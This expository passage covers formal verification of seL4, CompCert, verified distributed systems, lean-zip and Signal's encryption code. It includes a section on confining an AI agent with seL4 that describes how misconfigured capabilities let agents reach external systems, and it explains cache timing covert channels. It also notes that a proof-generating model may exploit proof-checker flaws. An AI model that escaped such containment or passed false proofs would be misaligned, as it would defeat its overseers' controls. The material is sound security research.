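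Proving the kernel correct took much more work than writing it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report two person-years to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct and nine more for proof tools and methods. The last two figures together match the total of around 20 person-years in Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), *QED at Large*. Donaldson gives about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 for each line of code, and cites one new feature that took about a person-year to re-verify. Heiser says the proofs now exceed a million lines. He argues that the initial effort was no greater than for conventional high-assurance software, but accepts that only a highly reusable program justifies it.

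The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unproved code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The count of zero is the project's own and covers only departures from the specification, so it would not include a mistake in the specification itself, such as allowing something users did not want. The project tests verified code partly to catch such mistakes.

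A 2026 release fits the same pattern. It fixed faults in unverified configurations and followed an audit of the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic, an AI company, for reporting some of the issues.

### The HACMS exercises

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote attack. Under its attacker model, the red team had all the source code and design documents but no physical access, and the hardware was assumed to be correct. The programme's two aircraft were Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, and a small quadcopter with open-source software.

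The red team first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, locked out the legitimate operator and flew it. According to Klein and colleagues, the team gained enough control of the helicopter in 2013 to crash it or send it anywhere.

The first rebuilt quadcopter did not use seL4. Engineers rewrote much of its software in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the aircraft drops any message without valid authentication. The red team again had six weeks and could not break in.

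seL4 came in with the second phase. The engineers gave the quadcopter a flight computer, which kept it stable, and a mission computer, which handled communications and flight plans. On the mission computer seL4 separated two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran Linux with an unverified vision application and low-level drivers for the camera and Wi-Fi. Boeing arranged the helicopter's software in a similar way.

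This time DARPA gave the red team root access to the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in, so it could run any program there with administrator rights. Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the team had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted the flight of either vehicle. In one trial it attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the vision application, but every flight-critical function kept working. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the pilot did not have to touch the controls.

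The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more reserved than the account by Fisher and her co-authors, who managed the programme for DARPA. The red team credits the engineers with an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope. Others arose because non-expert users misunderstood what a verification tool guaranteed. The rest were faults in specifications. One aircraft could violate its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay within, and an attacker could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its specification modelled braking badly. None of these vulnerabilities involved a breach of the kernel's isolation.

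Only part of this is evidence about seL4. The first rebuilt quadcopter resisted remote attack without seL4, which is evidence for authentication and memory-safe code. The contrast with 2013 is hard to interpret because the engineers replaced much more than the kernel. The root-access exercise is direct evidence about seL4, because only the kernel, its configuration and a few permitted channels separated the attackers from the critical software. However, neither account describes the same exercise with an unverified kernel, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the proof and how much from dividing the software well.

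Like any red-team exercise that finds no breach, this one gives no 3/n bound on the failure rate. It was more useful as a test of the proof's assumptions. The proof already ruled out an escape through a bug in the kernel's C code, so the attackers had a better chance with a capability granted by mistake, a device that wrote to the wrong memory, or a flaw in a component that accepted messages from Linux. Klein and colleagues say the exercise helped uncover missed assumptions and interface problems. On these two aircraft, the red team found no such problem that let it escape the partition.

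The red team's task was to escape the Linux partition or disrupt the vehicle. The result is therefore good evidence about integrity, but much weaker evidence about whether secrets could have leaked into the Linux partition from its neighbour.

### Timing channels

The published assumptions are also weakest for confidentiality. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, points out that merely accessing memory changes the internal state of the hardware. Suppose two components take turns on one processor and the policy forbids them to communicate. The receiver first fills the cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data) with its own data. During its turn, the sender either reads a large block of memory, which pushes the receiver's data out of the cache, or does nothing. The receiver then times its own reads, interpreting slow reads as 1 and fast reads as 0.

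Neither component has accessed the other's memory, and the kernel has followed its specification. The confidentiality theorem still holds because its hardware model has no clock. The sender can also leak information unintentionally. For example, an encryption routine whose memory accesses depend on its key can leak the key to a neighbour that measures time.

To measure such a channel, researchers can run a sender that transmits known values, record the receiver's timings and calculate how much information each timing carries. If the sender transmits 0 and 1 equally often and the receiver guesses either one correctly with probability q, each turn carries

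1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

At q = 0.5 the receiver is guessing and the result is zero. At q = 0.9 it is 0.53 bits per turn, so at 1,000 turns a second a 256-bit key takes about half a second to send. If noise cuts q to 0.51, sending the key takes 15 minutes, which is still fast enough for most attackers.

David Cock and colleagues examined some timing channels on seL4 empirically in a 2014 study cited by Klein and colleagues. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the kernel's creators analysed channels on several Intel and ARM processors in 2018, along with the defences built into the hardware. A 2018 paper, also titled *Time Protection*, describes isolation in time as an open problem, unlike isolation in memory, which it considers solved.

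It proposes that the operating system protect time as it protects memory. The kernel divides shared caches between components and, when the processor switches between components, clears any shared state it cannot divide. Clearing can take longer if the previous component was busy, so the kernel must also make every switch take the same time. Existing processors don't give the kernel enough support to do this. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) adds an instruction to an open RISC-V processor. The instruction clears the vulnerable state and makes the duration of a switch independent of what ran before. Its designers tried it with an experimental version of seL4.

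*Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs* (Nair, 2025) reports that time protection works in an experimental version of seL4, but the proof is unfinished. One obstacle is that the 2009 theorem is about what the code does, whereas a timing leak depends on which memory addresses the code touches along the way. Liang (2025) works on this gap in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*. The seL4 proofs pass through an intermediate version of the kernel written in Haskell. Even if the Haskell version touches only its own partition of memory and the C version behaves identically, the C version might still touch memory outside that partition.

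The hardware is the other difficulty. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (July 2026), Sison wrote that the proof effort relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. This contract would replace the false assumption that the model contains every channel with a guarantee that processor designers could meet and testers could check. In the abstract of a September talk, Sison (2026) still listed verifying new mechanisms for communication between protected domains as a next step. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors, which the seL4 Foundation announced in 2026, rests on the published assumptions and so does not rule out timing channels.

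### Confining an AI agent

A developer could confine an AI agent much as the HACMS engineers confined the camera software. The agent's tools would run in a Linux virtual machine, and the payment gate would run in a separate component that alone held the capability for the network driver. By the integrity theorem, the agent could not edit the list of approvals. It also could not bypass the gate to reach the bank, because it would lack the necessary capability. The gate would still need its own proof that it makes the right decisions.

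All of this holds only if the configuration is right. If the developer also gives the agent's virtual machine a capability for the network driver, the kernel allows that access and its proofs still hold. Mistakes are easy to make because a system the size of the quadcopter's mission software contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The HACMS engineers therefore described the system as a diagram of components and connections. A tool called CAmkES generated the capabilities from the diagram, along with a proof that they match it. Another proof covers the program that sets up the capabilities at start-up, but in 2018 it applied to a precise model of that program, not to its code.

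Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a developer who simply installs seL4 may not have a verified kernel. Even a verified kernel does not by itself make a system that enforces isolation. This matters for agents because many servers that might host them have multicore x86 processors. The kernel's proofs cover only a single core, and its support for virtual machines on x86 is unverified. Network cards usually write directly to memory, but the proofs assume that such writes do not happen or do no harm. Some hardware can restrict these writes, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes that hardware into account.

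Disclosures in 2026 showed that misconfigured test environments not running seL4 had let AI agents reach external systems. A verified kernel would not prevent such errors, because its theorems take the configuration as given. Someone has to check separately that the permissions in force are the ones the developer intended.

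## CompCert and lean-zip: random testing of verified programs

The HACMS red team needed skilled people and weeks of work to attack a verified kernel. A fuzzer can run a program millions of times with little human effort. Researchers have fuzzed several programs with machine-checked proofs, including a compiler in an early and much-cited case.

### CompCert and its theorem

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Most compilers also rewrite the program to make it faster, and a faulty rewrite can change the program's results without warning.

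CompCert is a formally verified compiler for a large subset of C. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives its correctness theorem: if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. A program has undefined behaviour if it performs an operation for which the C standard permits any result, such as reading past the end of an array.

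According to Donaldson, CompCert has 42,000 lines written in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. About 6,000 of them are the compiler, 4,000 describe the languages it translates between, and 32,000 are the proof.

### Random C programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). It was difficult to generate programs with exactly one meaning. The C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several results. Two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that depends on either, so a difference would not reveal a bug.

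Csmith builds each program from small pieces:

1. It picks a kind of statement or expression that the grammar allows at that point, using a table of probabilities.
2. It picks or creates the variables and functions that the new piece needs.
3. It works out which variables the piece may read or write and where its pointers may lead, and discards the piece if the result could be unsafe.
4. It wraps arithmetic that might overflow in run-time checks and forces array indexes into range.
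5. It ends the program with code that prints a checksum of the global variables.

A test harness then compiles the program with several compilers, runs the resulting executables and compares the checksums. This is differential testing, with a majority vote to identify the faulty compiler. The method would miss an error that every compiler shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

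They reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers assigned their highest priority, which blocks a release, to 25 of the 79 bugs. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

CompCert was among them. One test function compared −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. The comparison −1 ≤ 0 is true, but the code CompCert generated returned false, evidently because it treated −1 as a large unsigned number. This bug and five like it were in unproved code in the front end, the part that reads the source code. The main developer later extended the proof to the conversions involved.

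Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert put a memory offset of −44,432 in an instruction's 16-bit field, which cannot hold a value below −32,768. The proof allowed this because the model set no limit on the field. The assembler, a separate program that turns assembly text into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find cases where CompCert's development version generated wrong code, despite about six years of processor time. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to stress the middle of a compiler, where optimisation happens. They found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. This is good evidence for the proof, because the tests concentrated on the part of the compiler that the proof covered.

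However, an unverified compiler can also reach a low failure rate on Csmith's programs. In an experiment with a million random programs, LLVM's rate of wrong code fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to about two programs in a million in version 2.8, after its developers had fixed many of the reported bugs. Csmith also generated no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory. The six processor-years of testing therefore give no evidence about how CompCert handles those features, but the theorem covers any that are part of CompCert's verified language.

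### What CompCert's proof still trusts

A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé went through everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code. They found bugs at both ends of the compiler and in the model of the processor:

- Reading the source: CompCert misapplied a rule about which of two variables with the same name a program refers to. It gave one array three bytes where the standard required four.
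- Printing assembly: unverified code writes out each instruction as text. It printed the operands of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. In a variant of CompCert, it printed "and" for "nand", which developers discovered by compiling random programs.
- Expanding shorthand: some instructions in the verified part stand for several real ones, such as those that copy a block of memory. A wrong test in the copying code led to incorrect programs on four processor families, without any warning.
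- Describing side effects: an expanded instruction may overwrite registers, the processor's own small storage slots, and the specification has to list them. Several lists were incomplete.

The incomplete lists apparently never affected a compiled program, because CompCert didn't keep lasting data in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used those registers and proved it correct, and the new compiler would have generated wrong code. Tests of the existing compiler could not have revealed this fault, since its output was right.

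The seL4 team checks its compiled kernels separately instead of using CompCert, partly because CompCert's assumptions about C might differ from those in the kernel's proofs.

### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent while machines crash and the network loses messages. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and all three systems had machine-checked proofs.

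Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also built a fuzzer for the environment. It duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes calls to the operating system fail. They spent more than eight months looking for protocol errors in particular and found none. They did find 16 other bugs:

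- Interface code, 11 bugs: this unverified layer connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Verdi's layer assumed that one read from the network always returns a whole request, and the server crashed when only part had arrived. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
- Verification tools, three bugs: two could make IronFleet's tools report an incorrect program as verified, and the third stopped verification from running.
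- Specifications, two bugs: in both cases a faulty program could have passed verification.

One of the 11 bugs involved code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function builds a list of the entries that a recovering server has missed, and calls itself once for each entry. The proof did not account for the memory these calls use. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the calls used up the memory reserved for them and the program crashed.

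All these bugs were in parts of the systems that typically had a few hundred lines of code, while each whole system had between 20,000 and 54,000. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a test kit that focuses on the interfaces of the proved code rather than the code itself, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its interface code.

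The study contrasts the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the many known ones in mature unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that the proofs took a great deal of work, so the fair comparison is with a system on which engineers spent the same resources using other methods. The study includes no such system, so it gives stronger support to the claim that the proofs worked than to the claim that they were the best use of the effort.

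### Specifications that rule out too little

IronFleet's specification bug resembles the payment gate that pays an approved invoice twice. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and the server should carry out the request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues removed the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification.

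IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Whether or not it counts as a bug, a programmer who relied on the word "verified" could have built a service that carried out some requests twice.

The seven-line change is an example of a general method for testing a specification. Fonseca and colleagues automated the method with a tool that disables statements and conditions in the program and then runs the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably doesn't depend on what the disabled code did, and someone should check whether it should.

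*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) looked for faulty specifications in industrial software. Amazon had published 169 small proofs, each covering one function in a library of basic C data structures. The proofs use bounded model checking. Over a year, Priya and colleagues ran all 169 with a second model checker and 153 with a tool that explores a program's paths symbolically. They found no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications.

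One specification defined when a memory buffer is valid. A buffer records how many bytes it can hold and how many it holds now. A buffer with no memory should have a capacity of zero, but the specification only required its current length to be zero. It therefore accepted an empty buffer with no memory and a recorded capacity of 100 bytes. The error did not affect the original proofs because another assumption ensured that every buffer had some memory. When Priya and colleagues reported it, Amazon audited its proofs and found many similar problems.

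Another specification contained a check that the program could never reach. In simplified form, the check applied only when a was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, which is impossible. A model checker reports a violation only if some execution reaches the check and fails it, so the tool reported success. Logicians call such a property vacuously true. If the payment gate's model had capped all amounts at 1,000 pounds, the rule on larger payments would be vacuously true too, and the proof would succeed even for a gate that never checked approvals.

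Vacuity detection addresses this by testing separately whether any execution reaches the check. One way is to replace the check with one that always fails. If the tool still reports success, no execution reaches it. Amazon had measured which lines of code its proofs exercised, but the measurement missed this fault, possibly for several years. Vacuity detection also has gaps, because compilers delete code that can never run, sometimes including the check itself. Priya and colleagues had no good solution for this.

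### lean-zip

Language models now write both programs and proofs. An early example is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program and its proof are in the same language. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib to Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct.

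One of the main theorems is about a round trip. For every compression level and every piece of data shorter than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 blog post on kirancodes.me, describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library. The author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then gave the rest to an agent running Claude, Anthropic's language model. The agent set up 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib. Over about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times while tools checked for memory errors and undefined behaviour.

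The fuzzing found no memory fault in the verified application code. The 3/n rule, which would give a failure rate below one in 35 million, doesn't apply because fuzzers of this kind create new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new code, so the runs aren't independent. The result is also weaker evidence for the round-trip theorem than the number of runs suggests, because the monitoring tools detect bad memory accesses, not wrong output. Claude's own assessment credited the absence of memory errors largely to Lean's type system, which would give an unproved Lean program much of the same protection.

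The fuzzers found two bugs. One was in the archive parser, which reads ZIP files and had no theorems proved about it. A ZIP file's header gives the size of each compressed item, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the figure first.

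The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using 64-bit numbers that wrap round to zero at 2^64. For the largest possible n this gives

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23.

The program then had room for only 23 bytes but could write far more. A crafted ZIP file could trigger the error. It was much more serious than the parser bug because it had been present in every version of Lean 4 and could affect any Lean program that requested a block of that size. The author reported it, and a fix was pending when he published the post.

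The round-trip theorem did not cover any of this. It applies only to data that lean-zip compressed itself, but decompression programs often process files from unknown sources. It sets no limit on memory use and assumes that the runtime is correct. It would even hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, although the project also has proofs about the compression format. A later version of the theorem adds a maximum output size, which lets a caller refuse a small file that would expand enormously.

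The post's title therefore suggests that a proof failed, but none did. The post itself places both bugs outside what the proofs cover and calls the clean result for the application code the remarkable one. The title is fairer if "this program" means everything that runs when a person opens a ZIP file, which includes the parser and the runtime as well as the proved functions. The post invites that reading by introducing lean-zip as verified from end to end.

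### Faults in the proof checker

In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check of every proof, so a fault in the kernel could let a false theorem pass. Ringer and colleagues limit their survey to proof assistants with this kind of kernel.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof used a function that extracts part of a text. If the part starts at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean's native_decide command lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. With it, Trail of Bits could prove that the same extract was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows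 from a contradiction.

The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It was outside the kernel, so it did not affect proofs that don't rely on compiled code. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which are statements accepted without proof. For the false proof, this list contained the three standard axioms and a fourth that native_decide had added. Readers who looked only for Lean's tick marks would have missed this warning. The compiled function also had a memory-safety problem, which Lean's developers fixed within about three hours. They removed the contradiction five days after the report.

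Coq has had similar faults. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year. Several were in the machinery that speeds up calculations inside proofs, and one of these let users prove a contradiction from any type with more than 255 cases. They doubt that such bugs endanger CompCert, because its developers would have to exploit one by accident, in a way that escaped both inspection and testing.

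That argument assumes that authors are not trying to fool the checker. It is weaker for a language model that generates proofs until one passes, because the model may accidentally exploit a flaw in the checker that no honest author would use. Trail of Bits calls for more work to stop people from exploiting theorem provers to pass off false proofs, and recommends alternative kernels.

Lean's developers list three proof-checking kernels besides the original C++ one, two written in Rust and one in Lean itself. A public website runs independent kernels side by side. This is another use of differential testing, with proofs as the inputs, and it would also miss an error that all the kernels shared.

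A second kernel would not by itself have exposed the false proof of Fermat's theorem. The deduction was valid given the fourth axiom, so any kernel that allowed the axiom should have accepted the proof. Anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted source therefore has to check which axioms it uses as well as run another kernel.

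## Signal's encryption code: errors in specifications and in unverified code

Signal is a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, so only the devices in a conversation can read its messages. People have formally verified parts of its code in two very different ways. Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic software, verified parts of a library that Signal uses, and an outside cryptographer then found bugs in that library. In November 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced proofs about Signal's compiled code, most of them written by AI agents.

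Signal encrypts each message with a new key, derived so that an attacker who steals the current key cannot compute earlier ones. This property is called forward secrecy. The devices also keep mixing in fresh secrets, so that an attacker who copied the keys once and then lost access cannot read later messages. This is called post-compromise security. The mechanism that updates the keys is called a ratchet. Signal has added a post-quantum ratchet, meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break older ways of agreeing on keys. It uses ML-KEM, a standard method in which one device publishes a public key, a second device uses it to wrap a random secret, and the first unwraps the secret with its private key.

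### A partly verified library

Cryspen's library libcrux includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the company's programmers write new algorithms directly in Rust. A tool called hax translates the Rust into F*, a language for proofs, and the programmers then use F* to prove that the code runs safely and computes the right results. The proofs cover many core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA but not all of libcrux. Cryspen says each package's repository documents what the company has proved.

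The proofs for Signal's own ratchet code were also partial. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* states that they cover only the core of the new code. They are rechecked automatically after every change to flag any that might crash the program.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two of Cryspen's encryption libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, and his writings call Cryspen "CE Labs".

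One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. libcrux has several backends, which are versions of the same algorithm for different processors. A portable backend runs anywhere, while others use SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. The bug was a disagreement between backends about endianness, the order in which a program stores the bytes of a number. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328, which need two bytes each. In simplified form, such a disagreement plays out as follows:

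1. One backend has to store the number 258, which is 1 × 256 + 2. It writes the high byte first: 1, 2.
2. A second backend receives the two bytes and takes the first to be the low one.
3. It reads 1 + 2 × 256 = 513.
4. The calculation continues with the wrong number, the two sides derive different keys, and the message does not decrypt.

Each backend correctly reads back the numbers it writes, so a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's would hold for each backend separately, even with the bug present. To exclude the bug, a specification has to require that each of two backends can read what the other writes. A test that passes data between them would find the bug almost immediately, because only 13 of the 3,329 possible numbers have two equal bytes and so stay the same when the bytes are swapped.

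The other bugs in unverified code include an integer overflow that made a program reuse a nonce, the same kind of error that exposed WPA2 traffic. The code also lacked a mandatory check in X25519, a method for two devices to agree on a secret. Such checks reject malformed public keys that would force the secret to a value an attacker knows. The program that verifies ML-DSA signatures departed from the published standard in two places. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a flaw in another part of libcrux that let an attacker disrupt a service through its decryption code.

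### A missing step in a specification

The four bugs in specifications and proofs are more surprising, because specifications and proofs are supposed to rule out errors elsewhere. One was a missing inverse number-theoretic transform (NTT) in ML-KEM. The NTT is used as a shortcut for multiplying polynomials, and the inverse NTT is the last step. A small example shows what happens when that step is missing.

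Take polynomials of the form a + bX, count all numbers modulo 5, and replace X² with −1 wherever it occurs. The transform of a polynomial is the pair of its values at X = 2 and X = 3, the two numbers whose square is −1 modulo 5. To multiply 1 + X by 1 + 2X:

1. Transform both. 1 + X becomes (3, 4), and 1 + 2X becomes (0, 2).
2. Multiply position by position. The result is (0, 8), which is (0, 3) modulo 5.
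3. Apply the inverse transform, which finds the polynomial whose values at 2 and 3 are 0 and 3. It is 4 + 3X.

Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer: 1 + 3X + 2X² = −1 + 3X = 4 + 3X. A specification that stops after the second step defines the product as the pair (0, 3), which as a polynomial is 3X instead of 4 + 3X.

A program that follows the ML-KEM standard cannot satisfy a specification with such a gap. If a tool still reports that the program is verified, either it never compared the program with the specification or the proof depends on a false assumption. It would be worse if a programmer who trusted the specification changed the program until the proof succeeded, because the program would then compute the wrong product despite having a valid proof. An easy precaution is to run the specification on sample inputs whose correct outputs are known.

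The second ML-KEM bug was a wrong constant in the specification of decompression, the step that scales rounded numbers back up. The third was a false proof about converting data to bytes. In ML-DSA, a wrong specification of multiplication undermined proofs about the backend for AVX2, a set of SIMD instructions on Intel and AMD processors. Those proofs took the relevant behaviour as axioms. A proof checker accepts whatever follows from a false axiom, as happened with CompCert's faulty PowerPC model.

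These bugs correspond to at least three of the five places where the payment gate could fail. The missing transform and the wrong constant are errors in the property. The AVX2 axioms are part of the trusted base. The nine bugs in unverified code were outside the verification boundary, like the payment route that never calls the gate. None of these bugs needed an attacker with powers that a normal attacker model excludes.

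Kobeissi derived five types of failure at the verification boundary from the thirteen cases. He then compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types in both. The two projects differed considerably in how systematically they documented the boundary, whether they ran their proofs automatically on each change, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. This comparison supports his criticism better than the count of thirteen does, because any partly verified library has bugs outside its verified part, but a company can choose how it describes the boundary. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen advertised libcrux as a library that "has been formally verified".

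### The dispute over "verified code"

Cryspen responded on 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first findings. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes Cryspen's central claim that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Cryspen added that it would be very interested to hear of any bug its code-generation tools had introduced.

That statement predates much of the evidence. Kobeissi kept revising his paper until June, and a major rewrite raised the total to thirteen, with at least four inside the verification boundary. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six Cryspen projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms.

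The two sides also seem to mean different things by "verified code". If it means only the Rust that runs on a phone, a wrong specification is not a bug in it, and Cryspen's sentence could still be true given all four of Kobeissi's cases. Kobeissi includes the specifications and proofs. His usage is more helpful to a buyer, who pays for the proof because of what it is supposed to guarantee about the Rust.

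*RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, reports that Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan later told The Register "we did not do great with these advisories", referring to the public notices that warn users about a flaw. His remark concedes that the company handled the disclosures poorly, but it does not change the argument about the proofs.

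Kobeissi next analysed the translator. *Verification Facade* (2026) examines the 35 phases through which hax turns Rust into F*, and identifies three classes of difference between the Rust source and the F* version used in Cryspen's proofs. In one class, the translation distorts behaviour that matters for security. The proofs depend on hax translating correctly, so an error of this kind could leave a proof valid for the F* version but false for the program. A proof about the compiled program avoids that risk but needs a formal description of the processor.

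### AlphaProof Code and the compiled program

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced such a proof on 10 November in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. Their system, AlphaProof Code, is a group of AI agents that write specifications and proofs in Lean. It worked on only part of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the researchers linked libsignal to a small command-line program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They compiled it for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture, and verified the resulting binary.

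Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes two main layers of work. The agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program. For the upper layer, the researchers and agents specified Signal's cryptography, and about 1.2 million lines of Lean covered the reasoning about the protocol. For the lower layer, another 5.3 million lines connected the binary's instructions to the specification. Together these make up the 6.5 million lines that EconoTimes reports, although the description of DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million".

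The proof is about the binary, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, as with seL4 on some processors. The trusted base still contains Lean's kernel and about 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor descriptions. The other 6.5 million lines would not reveal an error in those specifications or descriptions.

The attacker differs between theorems. The main ones concern PQXDH, the handshake that starts a Signal conversation, together with the Triple Ratchet, which combines Signal's older ratchet with the post-quantum one. They cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, all against an attacker with a classical computer. The proofs are computational. Instead of assuming perfect encryption, as Lowe did, a computational proof considers every attacker program that finishes in a realistic time and bounds its chance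 of success. In simplified form, a typical bound for n sessions is

P(break the protocol) ≤ n × (P(break the key exchange) + P(break the encryption)).

If there are 2^30 sessions and each of the two components fails with probability at most 2^−100, the protocol fails with probability at most 2^−69. This bound depends on the two component probabilities, which cryptographers assume but do not prove.

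A separate theorem establishes that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer. This theorem is symbolic, like the Dolev–Yao analyses. The reported results therefore give less assurance against quantum attackers than against classical ones, even though the post-quantum ratchet is meant to stop quantum attackers. PQXDH is designed to protect only secrecy against quantum attackers, and Libnanews' *Signal* notes that mutual authentication in the handshake still depends on a classical assumption.

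DeepMind excluded key generation from the proof. Errors there can be disastrous. For example, a faulty change to a cryptographic library in the Debian operating system made users' keys guessable. A theorem about a session that starts with good keys would still hold despite such an error. According to Libnanews, the proof also assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic components satisfy their contracts, which state what each component must do. The endianness bug in libcrux was at about this level.

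### What the people did

AI agents did most of the writing, but ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the proofs and flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human attention, while Lean checked the rest. If the codebase includes all 6.5 million lines of proof, 1% is about 65,000 lines. The agents chose what to flag, so people might not have noticed a problem that the agents missed. This matters little for proofs, because Lean rejects invalid steps, but it could matter a great deal for specifications, where the full human review is the stronger safeguard.

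The whole project took four weeks. This is elapsed time for a team and many agents, so it is not directly comparable with the roughly 20 person-years spent on seL4. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost and that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis. Still, experts could not have written millions of lines of proof by hand in four weeks.

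Several press accounts claimed more than the theorems support. Tom's Hardware wrote of a "complete formal proof" and concluded that Signal is safe. The proof covers neither all of libsignal nor the Signal app, and Tom's Hardware itself notes that an attacker could add message-copying code to the app without affecting the proof. ETV Bharat's headline extended the result to WhatsApp, which uses the same protocol, but a theorem about one binary does not apply to another company's program. Tom's Hardware also said the seL4 proof took twenty years, apparently mistaking person-years for calendar time.

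### Putting two old bugs back

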